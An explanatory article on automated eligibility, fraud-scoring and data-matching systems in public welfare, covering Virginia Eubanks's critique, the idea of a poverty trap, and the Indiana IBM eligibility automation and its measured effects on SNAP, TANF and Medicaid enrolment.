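# Automated decisions in public benefits and the poverty trap

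## How benefits are automated, and what Eubanks argued

Governments in most rich countries, and in a growing number of poorer ones, use software to run parts of their welfare systems. The software checks who qualifies for aid, calculates payments, looks for error and fraud, and ranks people who are waiting for help. Much of this work concerns means-tested benefits, which are available only to people whose income or assets are below a limit. In the United States the main ones are SNAP (food assistance), TANF (cash aid to families with children) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes). People who rely on these benefits rarely have much savings, so a wrong decision, or a correct one that comes three months late, can leave them without medicine or a month's rent.

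Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany in New York State, brought automated benefits systems to wide public attention with her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. She argued that they deepen the hardship that officials buy them to manage. How far she is right depends a good deal on the system and the stage of a claim at which it is used.

### The life of a claim

The names and the order vary from country to country, but most benefit claims go through something like the following stages.

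| Stage | What happens | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The claimant proves her identity and reports income, assets and household members | Online forms and identity systems take in the claim |
| Verification | The agency checks her report against documents and other records | Programs query tax, wage or population registers and apply the eligibility rules |
| Payment | The agency works out the amount and pays it | Programs calculate the sum and load it on a card or send it to a bank account |
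| Recertification | At set intervals the recipient must prove eligibility again or lose the benefit | Programs send the notice, log the reply and may close the case when a deadline passes |
| Review | The agency re-examines some claims for error or fraud | Comparisons of records, or scores, pick out the claims |
| Recovery | The agency demands back money that it says it wrongly paid, sometimes with penalties and interest | Programs calculate the debt, send the demand and may deduct it from later payments |
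| Appeal | The claimant asks a senior official or a tribunal to overturn a decision | Usually little, though the disputed record sits in the agency's system |

An error at one of these stages can affect the later ones. If an agency records the wrong income at verification, the payment will be wrong, and a later review may find the discrepancy and leave the claimant with an overpayment debt. A recipient can also lose a benefit at recertification even though her circumstances haven't changed, for example because a form got lost or a letter went to an old address.

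*Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), by Philip Alston, then the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the subject, drew on some 60 submissions to show where benefits systems use software. India requires people to use Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that covers more than 1.2 billion people, before they can receive benefits. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014. A year later the province's auditor-general reported 1,132 cases of error in eligibility and payment amounts, involving about 140 million Canadian dollars, and caseworkers resorted to subterfuge to get their clients fair treatment. In Australia a jobseeker who misses a required activity can have payments suspended without any human official deciding it. Alston also passed on a complaint from the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, that online portals can obscure the legal decision itself, so that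 claimants do not know what they can contest.

Most automation in public benefits is ordinary administrative computing. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found that its members use artificial intelligence in social protection largely for chatbots, sorting documents and mail, and detecting fraud, while predictive uses are still limited. American agencies have gone further than many. An April 2026 article in The Nation, *We All Hate AI, but if You're Poor*, lists current uses in disability benefits for nearly 14 million people, SNAP fraud detection and predictions of child neglect. It also lists a no-bid federal contract for the data company Palantir to search for fraud by SNAP recipients.

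### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind is rule-based automation, software that applies fixed eligibility or penalty rules to a case without predicting anything. The same inputs always give the same answer. In Catalonia, for example, a 2015 law requires energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to customers who cannot pay and who meet criteria such as low income. Each month the company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. An official uploads it, and the software fetches each household's data from several public registers, applies the legal criteria and writes a report for the company. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes an older procedure with five data exchanges, three consent steps and a manual assessment, and cites an estimate that more than half of eligible households missed out. The OECD says take-up has since improved, but it gives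 no figure for the share that still misses out, and it chose the case partly for its safeguards.

Data matching compares a claimant's records with another database, such as tax or wage records, to find discrepancies. An agency might compare the earnings a claimant reported for March with those her employer reported to the tax office, and write to her if they differ. She may have hidden income, but it may also be that the employer reports by the quarter or that a clerk confused two people with the same name, so somebody has to investigate. Agencies also use data matching to help people. The OECD notes that some governments link their databases to adjust benefits and even to enrol people automatically.

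A risk score is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome, such as fraud, or by assessed need. To build a fraud score, analysts use statistics to find which recorded features went with fraud in past cases with known outcomes, then apply the resulting formula to new claims. The agency sets a threshold score above which it acts, for example by opening an investigation. South Korea's national health insurer scores clinics and hospitals this way to help investigators decide where to look first. Agencies elsewhere use the same technique to score claimants.

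Every such threshold produces false positives, people the system flags who do not have the condition it looks for. Suppose that 1,000 claims out of 100,000 are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about six in seven flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. Whether an agency can defend that depends on what it does next. The OECD makes this point about domestic violence calls, saying that people will accept more false alarms from a score that only sets the order of response than from one that triggers severe action. In benefits, a flag does a claimant little harm if it only prompts a clerk to review the claim, but she can lose her home if the agency stops the payment before that review.

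Other scores are used to ration help. Public employment services in many countries estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from data such as work history and education, and use the estimate to allocate training or counselling. Alston described one such system in Austria and noted that a Polish court had found a comparable scheme unconstitutional in 2018. The harmful mistake here is to score someone too low, because she then misses out on a course and may never learn why, even though nobody has accused her of anything.

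In public debate, all of these are often called risk scores or AI, although rule-based programs and data matches predict nothing. The OECD's definition of AI adds to the confusion by including Catalonia's fixed rules. The Nation repeats a count, based on a similarly broad definition, according to which AI decides some basic aspect of life for all 92 million low-income Americans. The distinction affects what one can learn from a scandal. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong for everyone in the same position, and a court or a programmer can correct it. A score gets some share of cases wrong, and the only way to judge it is to count its errors and compare them with those the agency would make without it.

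### Administrative burden and the poverty trap

Even a system that makes no mistakes can keep people from aid. Administrative burden is the time, paperwork, learning and stress that a person must bear to get or keep a benefit. It includes finding out that a programme exists, working out whether one qualifies, collecting payslips, waiting on hold and worrying about the answer. Some eligible people never apply because they have heard how difficult it is to get help and have decided that it is not worth the trouble, according to Rose Afriyie, quoted in New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018). Her organisation, mRelief, reduces the burden by letting people check their eligibility with ten questions on a phone, and software also reduced it in Catalonia. But software can also shift work from the agency's staff to claimants, who must scan, upload and re-enter what a caseworker once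 took down at a desk. This can effectively exclude people without internet access or much practice with computers, a difficulty that Alston heard about from Britain, Australia and Greece.

Burdens and errors of this sort raise the question of a poverty trap, a self-reinforcing process in which being poor causes a person to stay poor. (In Britain the phrase often refers to something else, the way benefits shrink as earnings rise, so that extra work hardly pays.)

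Economists who use "poverty trap" strictly mean that there is a critical level of income or assets. Households above it recover from a setback and return to roughly where they were, while those that fall below it keep getting poorer even after the setback has passed. Take a worker who needs a car to reach her job. If the gearbox fails when she has $2,000 in the bank, she repairs it and keeps working. If she has only $200, she loses the job and cannot save for another car, so a modest difference at the start becomes a large and lasting one. Used loosely, the term means only that setbacks make recovery slower and more expensive, though the household does eventually recover. One missed payment brings a late fee, the fee brings an overdraft, and each raises the chance or the cost of the next setback. Living in that condition is usually called precarity.

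To show a poverty trap in the strict sense, a researcher has to follow households for years and find that a temporary loss had a permanent effect, or at least fit the households' histories to one of economists' formal models of precarity. The loose sense only requires evidence that one loss led to others.

Eubanks's own family illustrates the loose sense. She tells the story in her book's introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent has published. In October 2015 four men beat up her partner, who needed six hours of facial surgery. Their insurer then refused more than $62,000 in charges because its database held no start date for the policy. Her employer's human resources staff got the coverage back within days, but she had to contest the refused claims one by one, many of the bills went to debt collectors, and correcting the one missing date took a year. The couple spent $15,000 that friends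 had raised and then their savings, after which they stopped paying the mortgage and ran up $5,000 on a new credit card. Some of that was the cost of the attack itself. Eubanks suspects that a fraud-detection algorithm had flagged them, since a new policy, late-night treatment and a prescription for oxycodone are all common warning signs. The insurer called it a technical error, and she concedes she will never know. She credits their recovery to flexible working hours, an employer willing to intervene and some knowledge of how such systems operate, and few people on TANF have all three.

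### From the county poorhouse to the digital poorhouse

Eubanks argues first from history. The book's first chapter, *From Poorhouse to Database*, begins with the depression of 1819, which put about a quarter of free adult men in the United States out of work. Boston had had a poorhouse since 1662, but confinement became the country's main way of dealing with poverty only in this period. Massachusetts asked Josiah Quincy III to study the "pauper problem". In 1821 he divided the poor into the "impotent", who could not work because of age or sickness, and the "able", who in his opinion were shirking. He blamed the problem on relief given to people in their own homes, because it made no such distinction, and proposed giving public aid only to those who would enter an institution. New York built 55 county poorhouses within a decade. At the one in Troy, Eubanks's home town, an 1857 inquiry found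 that the keepers had confined mentally ill inmates for up to six months at a time in cells measuring four and a half feet by seven.

Scientific charity came next. *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, an essay Eubanks wrote for Scientific American in November 2018, uses Josephine Shaw Lowell as its example of the movement. Lowell, a founder of the Charity Organization Society of New York City, urged governments in 1884 to stop poor relief, arguing that aid without prior moral investigation bred idleness and vice. Her movement sent investigators to question applicants' neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy. This was the beginning of modern casework and, in Eubanks's account, of gathering large files on poor families to classify them and predict their conduct. Scientific charity refused aid to newly freed African Americans and had close ties to eugenics.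 Eubanks told Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, that the Eugenics Record Office, with its detailed family trees of the "depraved", held the first "big data" set in the United States.

Eubanks told CityLab (2018) that she had learned from technical papers in the New York State Archives that computers entered welfare offices in the late 1960s and early 1970s, earlier than the 1980s or 1990s she had expected. A national welfare rights movement was winning in those years. Supreme Court decisions between 1968 and 1970 gave recipients due process and stopped officials from raiding poor women's homes to look for a man. People whom local offices had long turned away, especially Black women and unmarried mothers, joined the rolls. By Eubanks's figures, nearly half of people under the poverty line received cash aid around 1973, 30 per cent did a decade later, and fewer than 10 per cent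 did by 2018. She sees the new computers as part of a backlash. In her account, states bought them to detect fraud and tighten eligibility, and so cut the rolls without openly debating the cuts.

The timing is consistent with computers causing the fall, but does not prove it. The early 1970s also brought a recession and a reaction against the civil rights movement, both of which Eubanks mentions. In 1996, Congress replaced the old cash programme with TANF, which has time limits and work requirements. States determined to shrink their rolls could have done much of it with paper records. The history better supports her milder claim, made in both interviews, that the tools are "more evolution than revolution".

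Eubanks calls the present system of databases, algorithms and risk models the "digital poorhouse". She writes that it deters people from claiming aid, polices how they work, spend and bring up children, tries to predict what they will do next, and punishes those who do not comply. In a passage from her last chapter, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, she writes that diversion from public resources comes from the county poorhouse, investigation and classification from scientific charity, and the use of linked databases to "target, track, and punish" from the reaction against welfare rights. The comparison fails in one respect, she says, because the old poorhouse kept unemployed workers out of sight but close by in case employers wanted them again, whereas the digital one, in her view, responds to a middle-class fear of falling into poverty.

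Administrators in all three places Eubanks studied told her that resources were short and that the tools helped them make hard choices. She replies that the shortage is itself a political decision. She worries that software works as an "empathy override", letting officials turn away people they would find it very hard to refuse in person.

### How using services comes to count against a family

Eubanks argues that predictive models can trap poor families in a feedback loop. A family that can pay for a nanny, a private therapist or a rehabilitation clinic leaves no public record, but when a poor family turns to the county for the same help, the county stores the contact. If somebody later reports that family for suspected neglect, a model trained on county records may count those contacts as signs of risk, which raises the family's score and makes an investigation more likely. Eubanks writes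 in Scientific American that such a model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The investigation adds another record, and Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed Eubanks's book for Jotwell, writes that a girl whose parents were investigated can have a higher score when she is a mother herself.

Fear of a high score might also lead parents to avoid public services, and the strain of going without could produce the neglect that the model predicts. Eubanks presents this as a possibility to test, not as a finding.

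One of her examples involves no scoring. In 2014 the administration of Maine governor Paul LePage searched the records of TANF payment cards and published a list of 3,650 withdrawals from cash machines in liquor stores, smoke shops and places outside the state. The list covered about 0.33 per cent of the 1.1 million withdrawals recipients made in the period (the introduction in the Milwaukee Independent gives 0.03 per cent, apparently a slip). The data showed where people had withdrawn cash but not what they had bought. Legislators responded with a bill that would have required TANF families to keep all their receipts for twelve months. Eubanks calls this pattern, in which data about a distrusted group is used to justify collecting more, a "feedback loop of injustice".

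In Maine, and in the scoring of neglect reports, scrutiny leads to more scrutiny. This becomes a poverty trap, in either sense, only if the scrutiny makes people lose money, housing, work or custody of their children, and the loss sends them back to the services that generate the records. Many of the families Eubanks met believe that this happens. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*, she reports that the systems feel to them like "a piling on", which singles them out for surveillance or diverts them from resources they need. She told Adler-Bell about a "ratcheting effect" in child protection, where the agency raises the standard of parenting it expects while the family lacks the means to meet it. Such testimony is good evidence that particular people suffered a series of losses, but measuring how often those losses lead to more scrutiny requires other methods.

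### Three places and 105 interviews

Eubanks studied an attempt to automate eligibility for public assistance in Indiana, a system in Los Angeles that scores homeless people to match them with scarce housing, and a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child abuse and neglect. Over three years she conducted 105 interviews, sat in family court, observed a child abuse hotline, filed freedom of information requests, read court filings and went to dozens of community meetings. In each place she first approached organisations that work with the families most affected, then talked to caseworkers, administrators, police officers and scholars.

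Eubanks ordered her cases deliberately. She told Adler-Bell that readers find Indiana easy to condemn, and that she did not want them to stop there. The people behind the Los Angeles system meant well. Officials in Allegheny County had done everything that progressive critics of algorithms ask for, including publishing details of the model and involving the public in its design, and she still regards the result as dangerous. This makes sense as a research design, because if harm occurs even under careful and well-meaning management, bad intentions cannot be the whole explanation.

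The weakness is in the sampling. People who come to a researcher through support groups are more likely than others to have a grievance, and Eubanks chose the three places because they illustrated a trend she already had in mind. Her interviews therefore show what can happen, often in close detail, but not how common it is. She does include people who fared well. She told CityLab that some people in Los Angeles called the scoring system "a gift from god" because it had got them housed.

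In *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, Pacific Standard's reviewer complained that Eubanks extrapolates a national picture almost entirely from three case studies, and that the role she assigns to technology is often unclear. In the reviewer's account, Indiana's governor wanted fewer people on the rolls, and a program "barely more sophisticated than a ticket dispenser" was there for show. In Los Angeles the problem was a lack of housing, and Eubanks warns that police may exploit the survey answers but gives no example of their doing so. The reviewer saw something new only in Allegheny County, where the software brings together a family's whole history with the state. Russell-Prywata's *Book Review*, for the London School of Economics, was warmer. She admired the storytelling and noted the book's many statistics, but wondered whether readers with different politics would need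 more context to see past a few tragic cases.

Wykstra (2018) objects that Eubanks spends little time separating the effects of human decisions from those of technology, and that in the Allegheny chapter she never says what evidence would satisfy her that a tool was fairer or more accurate than human judgment alone. Wykstra suspects Eubanks's real point is that new tools do little for people in need as long as the policies around them stay stingy and punitive. This seems the best reading of the book, and it makes the argument much easier to support. Showing that software made matters worse requires the error rates of the caseworkers who did the job before, while showing that it didn't help much requires only evidence that people are still without aid or a home. That evidence doesn't establish whether anyone would gain if the agency switched the software off.

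Eubanks grants that bias among frontline staff has long been a problem, but argues that the tools "just move it to a different place", from caseworkers to the data and the code, where it is harder to see and can affect many more people. At an event that New America reported in February 2018, she said she did not think anything inherent in the technology makes it punitive: "There's nothing specific about automation that does that." In Indiana, the software cut people off when a form was missing. A review for EPIC, an association of ethnographers who work in industry, points out that the software's designers had decided to treat a missing form as a refusal to comply. They could have had the same program send a reminder instead.

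Eubanks wants universal minimum standards instead of finer sorting: fully funded programmes, decent pay, and support for people who care for others. In the meantime, she asks designers whether a tool increases the self-determination of poor people, and whether anyone would tolerate it if its targets were not poor. Tushnet, in Jotwell, agrees that a government that could sort people less should not replace biased caseworkers with biased algorithms. She is less sure that human understanding would work as well as Eubanks hopes. She also doubts that the second question rules out very much, because better-off people resist so little when private companies target them.

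## Indiana: automated eligibility and lost benefits

Eubanks's first case is Indiana's automated eligibility system, which did not use prediction. In October 2007 IBM began processing SNAP, TANF and Medicaid claims for the state, and by the following May it had replaced local caseworkers with web forms, fax lines and call centres in 59 of the 92 counties. Calls went unanswered, documents went missing and people lost benefits for which they qualified. The state cancelled the contract in December 2009. The other 33 counties had kept their caseworkers, so economists could later compare the two groups and estimate how much the change had reduced enrolment.

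### From caseworkers to a task queue

Governor Mitch Daniels, who had already privatised toll roads and prison meals, announced the plan in 2006. The contract was worth $1.3 billion over ten years (Wu and Meyer, 2023, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*). Daniels hoped to reduce fraud and administrative costs, move recipients into work and let people apply without visiting an office. IBM would handle applications and recertifications, but the state would still make the final decision on who qualified.

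His evidence that the old system bred fraud was thin. Eubanks told NPR that he kept returning to one case, in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to take about $8,000. Wu and Meyer mention a larger one, in which a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church took $62,000. Indiana's error rate for food assistance in 2007 was slightly above the national average but lower than in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. The state also did fairly well at reaching people in need, with 74 per cent of those eligible receiving food stamps, as SNAP was then called. It lagged in cutting the rolls, however. Its caseload fell by 6 per cent in the ten years after the 1996 welfare reform, against 58 per cent nationally. Eubanks gives these last figures in The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, where she asks whether the loss of benefits was intentional. That is a fair question given the figures,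 but they don't establish intent.

Under the old system, each caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the whole application. With automation, about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The software broke each case into tasks, such as indexing a document or holding an interview, and put them in a queue that covered all the automated counties. Whoever was free took the next task, so a claimant who called twice spoke to two people, and neither knew her case. Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker from Fort Wayne, told Eubanks, "We became slaves to the task system."

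IBM also wanted every record in electronic form. The state had not digitised its decades of paper files, Eubanks wrote in Scientific American, so recipients had to resend all their documents, even those they had submitted years before. They faxed millions of pages to a processing centre in Marion. So many disappeared that advocates called the centre "the black hole in Marion". Wu and Meyer, citing Eubanks's book, report that about 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007 and that nearly 283,000 had been lost by early 2009.

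The lost pages did so much damage because IBM's staff treated a missing document, one too dark to read, or a missed telephone interview as a refusal to help establish eligibility. The usual result was a denial, or a notice that benefits were about to end, for "failure to cooperate". The notices never specified the mistake, so recipients often could not tell which of dozens of pages to send again. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a denial just to make their processing times look better. Applicants could reapply or appeal, but either could take months.

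Some people could hardly use the new system. Nearly half of low-income families had no internet access, and those in Muncie lined up at the public library, where staff and volunteers read out questions about their health and Social Security numbers. Dionna McGairk, who is deaf, had to do a telephone interview with operators who did not understand the relay service that deaf callers use.

Indiana had some warning of this from Florida and Texas. Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004 and cut its welfare staff by 40 per cent. Libraries and charities were left to help applicants, though they had little money or training for the work. Texas hired Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance and other programmes. Accenture wrongly ended 6,000 children's Medicaid cases, and Texas cancelled the contract in 2007, the year Indiana's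 rollout began.

### Muncie, and a million denials

Muncie was the largest city in the first group of counties. Applicants there waited on hold for 20 or 30 minutes, and some missed the callback because they had used up their mobile phone minutes. By February 2008 the number of households on food stamps in the surrounding county had fallen by more than 7 per cent, while requests for food assistance had risen by 4 per cent statewide. Calls to a local helpline about food pantries doubled. Hospitals, nursing homes and pharmacies did not receive the Medicaid payments they expected.

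In May about 500 people came to a town hall meeting, where dozens of recipients testified. Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, had lost her Medicaid and could not afford insulin for seven months. She spent two days in intensive care and feared damage to her kidneys and eyes. By the end of May, Indiana had extended the system to 47 more counties.

Eubanks's best-known figure for the episode is a million denials of benefits in three years, 54 per cent more than in the previous three. That implies about 650,000 denials in the earlier period and an increase of roughly 350,000. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with IBM, because the recession brought in more applicants, and more applications lead to more denials, both correct and mistaken. One person can also be denied several times. The figure covers all of Indiana, but the automated counties had only 48 per cent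 of the state's caseload, and none of them had switched before October 2007. The figure is good evidence that getting aid became harder in these years, but measuring the effect of automation requires comparing counties.

Omega Young was one of those who lost benefits. In the autumn of 2008 she got a notice to recertify for Medicaid. She was in hospital with ovarian cancer, so she called her local office to say she could not make the appointment. The agency cut her off for failure to cooperate. By Eubanks's account, she could no longer afford her medication, lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments, and could not pay her rent. Young died on 1 March 2009. She won her appeal the next day, and the agency restored all her benefits.

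Her situation was so precarious that one missed appointment led to the loss of medicine, food, transport and rent within a few months. Nothing in the story suggests that a computer miscalculated. The rule was to close a case after a missed interview, and the queue had no caseworker who knew her and could set the rule aside. The appeal corrected the decision, but too late. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services told Eubanks that an applicant might win after a year, and that most people stop getting medical care while they wait.

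### Indiana v. IBM

The state stopped the expansion in January 2009 and agreed a corrective plan with IBM in July. Daniels then ended the contract, calling the scheme a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". He replaced the scheme with a hybrid system that kept some of the modernisation but moved eligibility work back to local offices, where claimants had more chance to meet a caseworker.

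IBM and the state sued each other. IBM blamed economic, political and natural events for the failure. The state's 2010 complaint, as Wu and Meyer summarise it, describes a woman with terminal cancer who lost Medicaid and then food stamps after missing an interview while in hospital. This is apparently Young's case, which Indiana was now using against IBM, although the state had kept final authority over eligibility.

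The trial judge, David Dreyer, wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case", found Indiana in breach of the contract and awarded IBM $52 million. The appeal courts disagreed with him about the breach, and Indiana's Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM had materially breached the contract. When the litigation ended in 2019, IBM owed the state about $78 million, net of what the state owed IBM. The people who had lost benefits were not parties to this commercial dispute.

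### Comparing 59 counties with 31

Derek Wu of the University of Virginia and Bruce Meyer of the University of Chicago used the halted expansion as a natural experiment. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes over time in places that got it with changes in places that did not. If SNAP enrolment rose by 5 per cent in automated counties and by 20 per cent elsewhere, the automated counties would show no loss on their own, but their enrolment would be about 12.5 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (1.05 / 1.20 = 0.875). Something similar happened in the counties that switched in 2008, because the recession was pushing up SNAP enrolment everywhere.

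In simplified form, the equation that Wu and Meyer fitted is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

Each observation is one county in one month. "Automated" equals 0 until IBM's system reached that county and 1 from then on, even after the state dismissed IBM. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as one always being poorer than another, and the month effect accounts for statewide changes in a given month. The coefficient β is then roughly the proportional change in enrolment that followed the arrival of IBM's system, averaged over the next three or six years. Wu and Meyer took enrolment from state records of nearly 3 million recipients, which they linked to federal tax data to see how well off people had been beforehand.

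The study leaves out Marion County, which contains Indianapolis, and Lake County, which contains some of the outskirts of Chicago. IBM never reached either, and both are so much larger and more urban than the rest that they would have made a poor comparison. That left 31 counties to compare with the 59 automated ones. The automated counties were still poorer and more rural on average, but this doesn't bias the results as long as the two groups would have followed parallel trends without IBM. Nobody can observe that directly, but SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in step for the previous 18 years.

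After one year, enrolment in the automated counties was lower than it would otherwise have been by 15 per cent for SNAP, 24 per cent for TANF and 4 per cent for Medicaid.

| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between recertifications | 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 12 months |
| Recipients still enrolled a year after joining | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Fall in enrolment after one year | 24% | 15% | 4% |
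| Average fall over three years | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Rise in the share leaving each month, in percentage points | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Gap six years after the rollout | None | 3% (not distinguishable from zero) | 2% |

In September 2007 about 251,000 people in the automated counties received SNAP, 36,000 received TANF and 352,000 received Medicaid. The first-year falls amount to about 38,000, 9,000 and 14,000 people respectively, and these groups overlap a good deal. The totals are far below Eubanks's figure of a million, partly because hers counts decisions, while these count people missing from the rolls at one moment. A mother who lost SNAP in March and got it back in June would not be counted in the first-year fall, though she had gone three months without it.

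Over three years, counties with above-median poverty rates lost 8 percentage points more SNAP enrolment and 14 points more TANF enrolment than other counties, other things being equal. The first counties to switch also did worse than the later ones. They were under the system for longer, and Wu and Meyer suggest that the later counties had more time to prepare.

### Why cash aid fell furthest

The same company ran the same procedures for all three programmes, yet TANF lost six times as large a share of its recipients as Medicaid. The difference arose mostly among people already receiving benefits. Rates of new entry fell by similar amounts in all three, between 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points a month, but the share of recipients leaving each month rose a lot in TANF and SNAP and hardly at all in Medicaid.

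Wu and Meyer attribute this to TANF recipients having to prove their eligibility more often. If IBM's procedures added a 5 per cent risk of losing a benefit at each recertification, someone who recertified twice a year would face an added risk of nearly 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for someone who recertified once. TANF families also had to report every change in income between recertifications, and each report required more documents that could go missing. Their incomes changed often because most adults on the programme had to work or look for work.

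Wu and Meyer tested whether TANF enrolment fell more because TANF recipients were poorer and less able to cope with any paperwork. They followed some 31,500 people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. If that were the reason, these people should have lost the three benefits at about the same rate. Instead, their enrolment fell over three years by 10 per cent in TANF, 4.5 per cent in SNAP and a statistically insignificant 0.5 per cent in Medicaid. These figures are close to those for all existing recipients of each programme, so the programmes' rules must account for most of the difference.

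The test does not separate the effect of the interval's length from the effects of other features of each programme. Hospitals and clinics have a financial reason to help patients stay on Medicaid, while TANF aims to move people off aid and gives them less help in staying. Still, paperwork seems to be the mechanism. Some TANF cases cover only children, often living with a grandparent, and have little or no income to verify and no work requirement. The rate of leaving did not rise in those cases, but it rose by 1.75 percentage points a month in cases with an adult, from a base of about 12 per cent.

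### Who was lost at entry and at exit

Economists disagree about whom bureaucratic obstacles keep out. Some argue that the obstacles usefully screen out people with jobs and other options, who won't spend a day on hold for a small benefit, while people in real need will. Others argue that they keep out the people in most trouble, who are ill, have little schooling or are too worried about this week's rent to keep track of a deadline. Wu and Meyer found evidence of both effects in Indiana, at different stages of a claim.

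People who left SNAP in automated counties had incomes before the rollout about 8 per cent lower than would be expected of leavers. They had also been on the programme longer, received larger benefits per person, and were more likely to live with a disabled person. Ordinary leavers, many of whom go because they have found work, still made up most of the group, so a small shift in its average can hide a large difference among the additional leavers. The share of leavers with a disabled household member rose only from about 21 to 22 per cent. But the monthly rate of leaving rose by an eighth, so only one leaver in nine left because of IBM's system. For so small a group to raise the average that much, about 31 per cent of them must have had a disabled household member, close to the 32 per cent among all SNAP recipients. This rough calculation suggests that the people pushed out by the new procedures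 resembled those who stayed rather than those who normally leave.

The pattern at entry was the opposite. New SNAP recipients in automated counties had incomes about 9 per cent lower than expected and benefits per person about 8 per cent higher. Since fewer people were entering, and those who did were poorer, Wu and Meyer infer that the obstacles had mainly deterred better-off applicants. This inference is less direct, because they observed the people who got in and not those who gave up. Some entrants were also returning after IBM's procedures had cut them off, which is how Wu and Meyer explain the quick recovery of SNAP entry rates. If these returning recipients were poorer than usual applicants, they would have lowered the average income even if no better-off applicants had been deterred.

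They reconcile the two theories by arguing that burdens screen out people at both extremes of need, but tend to do so at different stages. Those with the least need apply, find the process tiresome and drop out, while those with the greatest need are on the programme for years and so face recertification repeatedly. An official who looked only at the remaining caseload would have missed this, because people still on SNAP were slightly poorer than before, and by the usual measure the system had improved targeting.

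Studies of SNAP in ordinary times support parts of this account. Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied recipients who failed to recertify because the agency had given them a later interview date. Most soon returned to the programme, but a quarter stayed off for over a year, and those who lost benefits for this reason were as needy as the average participant. Unrath (2021), by contrast, found that California's periodic reports mainly removed households that were ineligible or had higher earnings, as the filter theory predicts, but most households that left still appeared to have incomes low enough to qualify. Recertification doesn't always fall hardest on the poorest, though it regularly removes people who are still entitled to help. Indiana's procedures were also much harsher than a routine form, which may explain part of the difference.

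The system probably excluded some people who should not have had benefits. The share of SNAP cases that were overpaid fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and the contract was partly meant to prevent such errors. A government may reasonably accept some wrongful denials in order to reduce wrongful payments, but Wu and Meyer object that in Indiana the wrongful denials were concentrated among the needier recipients.

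### How long the losses lasted, and how firm the estimates are

TANF enrolment in the automated counties was 27 per cent lower after two years, but the gap had closed six years after the rollout. Few people stay on TANF for long, and adults in Indiana may receive it for only 24 months, so almost everyone on the rolls in 2007 would have left by then anyway. SNAP enrolment recovered most of its losses. Medicaid enrolment had the smallest but most persistent fall, and was still 2 per cent lower four years after the state dismissed IBM.

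That last result bears most directly on a poverty trap, since a temporary disruption seems to have had a lasting effect, but it is also statistically the weakest. Wu and Meyer's main calculation of uncertainty treats each county as a separate unit. IBM switched on whole regions at a time, so a plant closure or a flood in one region could look like an effect of automation in a dozen counties. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this by grouping the counties into six regions, the chance of seeing three-year gaps as large as theirs with no true effect was about 6 per cent for SNAP, 7 per cent for TANF and 26 per cent for Medicaid. Over six years, only the SNAP figure stayed under 10 per cent. With so few regions, the test can easily miss a real effect, but the evidence that the Medicaid losses persisted is still weak.

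The SNAP estimate depends somewhat on how one accounts for the recession. When Wu and Meyer controlled for local unemployment, the average three-year fall shrank from 9.9 to 6.6 per cent. The fall in Medicaid halved to 1.5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, while the fall in TANF shrank only from 18.5 to 15.8 per cent. Unemployment seems to have risen a little less in the automated counties, so part of the SNAP gap probably reflects stronger demand elsewhere. The remaining SNAP fall is still much larger than chance would be likely to produce, if counties are treated as independent.

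Other checks support a real effect on SNAP. Results were similar when the comparison group included counties across the border in neighbouring states. A comparison of all Indiana with a weighted blend of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, also gave similar results, with statewide SNAP enrolment about 10 per cent below the blend at the widest gap. Wu and Meyer also looked at programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare did not change, as expected. However, the number of people on Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by nearly 3 per cent. Wu and Meyer suggest that claimants without a caseworker no longer heard about other programmes. The fall could also mean that the two groups of counties were diverging for reasons unrelated to IBM.

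None of this shows what happened to the people who lost benefits. Enrolment in a county can stay low because the same households never came back or because new ones stopped applying, and a household that leaves Medicaid may have found other insurance. In 2020 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research funder, gave a doctoral grant to study the later earnings, occupations, solvency and health of people removed from the rolls (Equitable Growth, *The impacts of welfare cuts on well being during the great recession*). Wu and Meyer still listed these outcomes as future work in their 2023 paper.

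### Debt and crime in the automated counties

The closest evidence comes from Bhardwaj and Tabak's unpublished paper *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime* (2023), which is also part of Tabak's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on applied microeconomics* (2023). They applied the same kind of comparison to Indiana residents' finances. In the automated counties, more accounts went to debt collectors, the balances in collection grew, more people filed for bankruptcy, and credit scores fell. Crime, mainly property crime, also rose.

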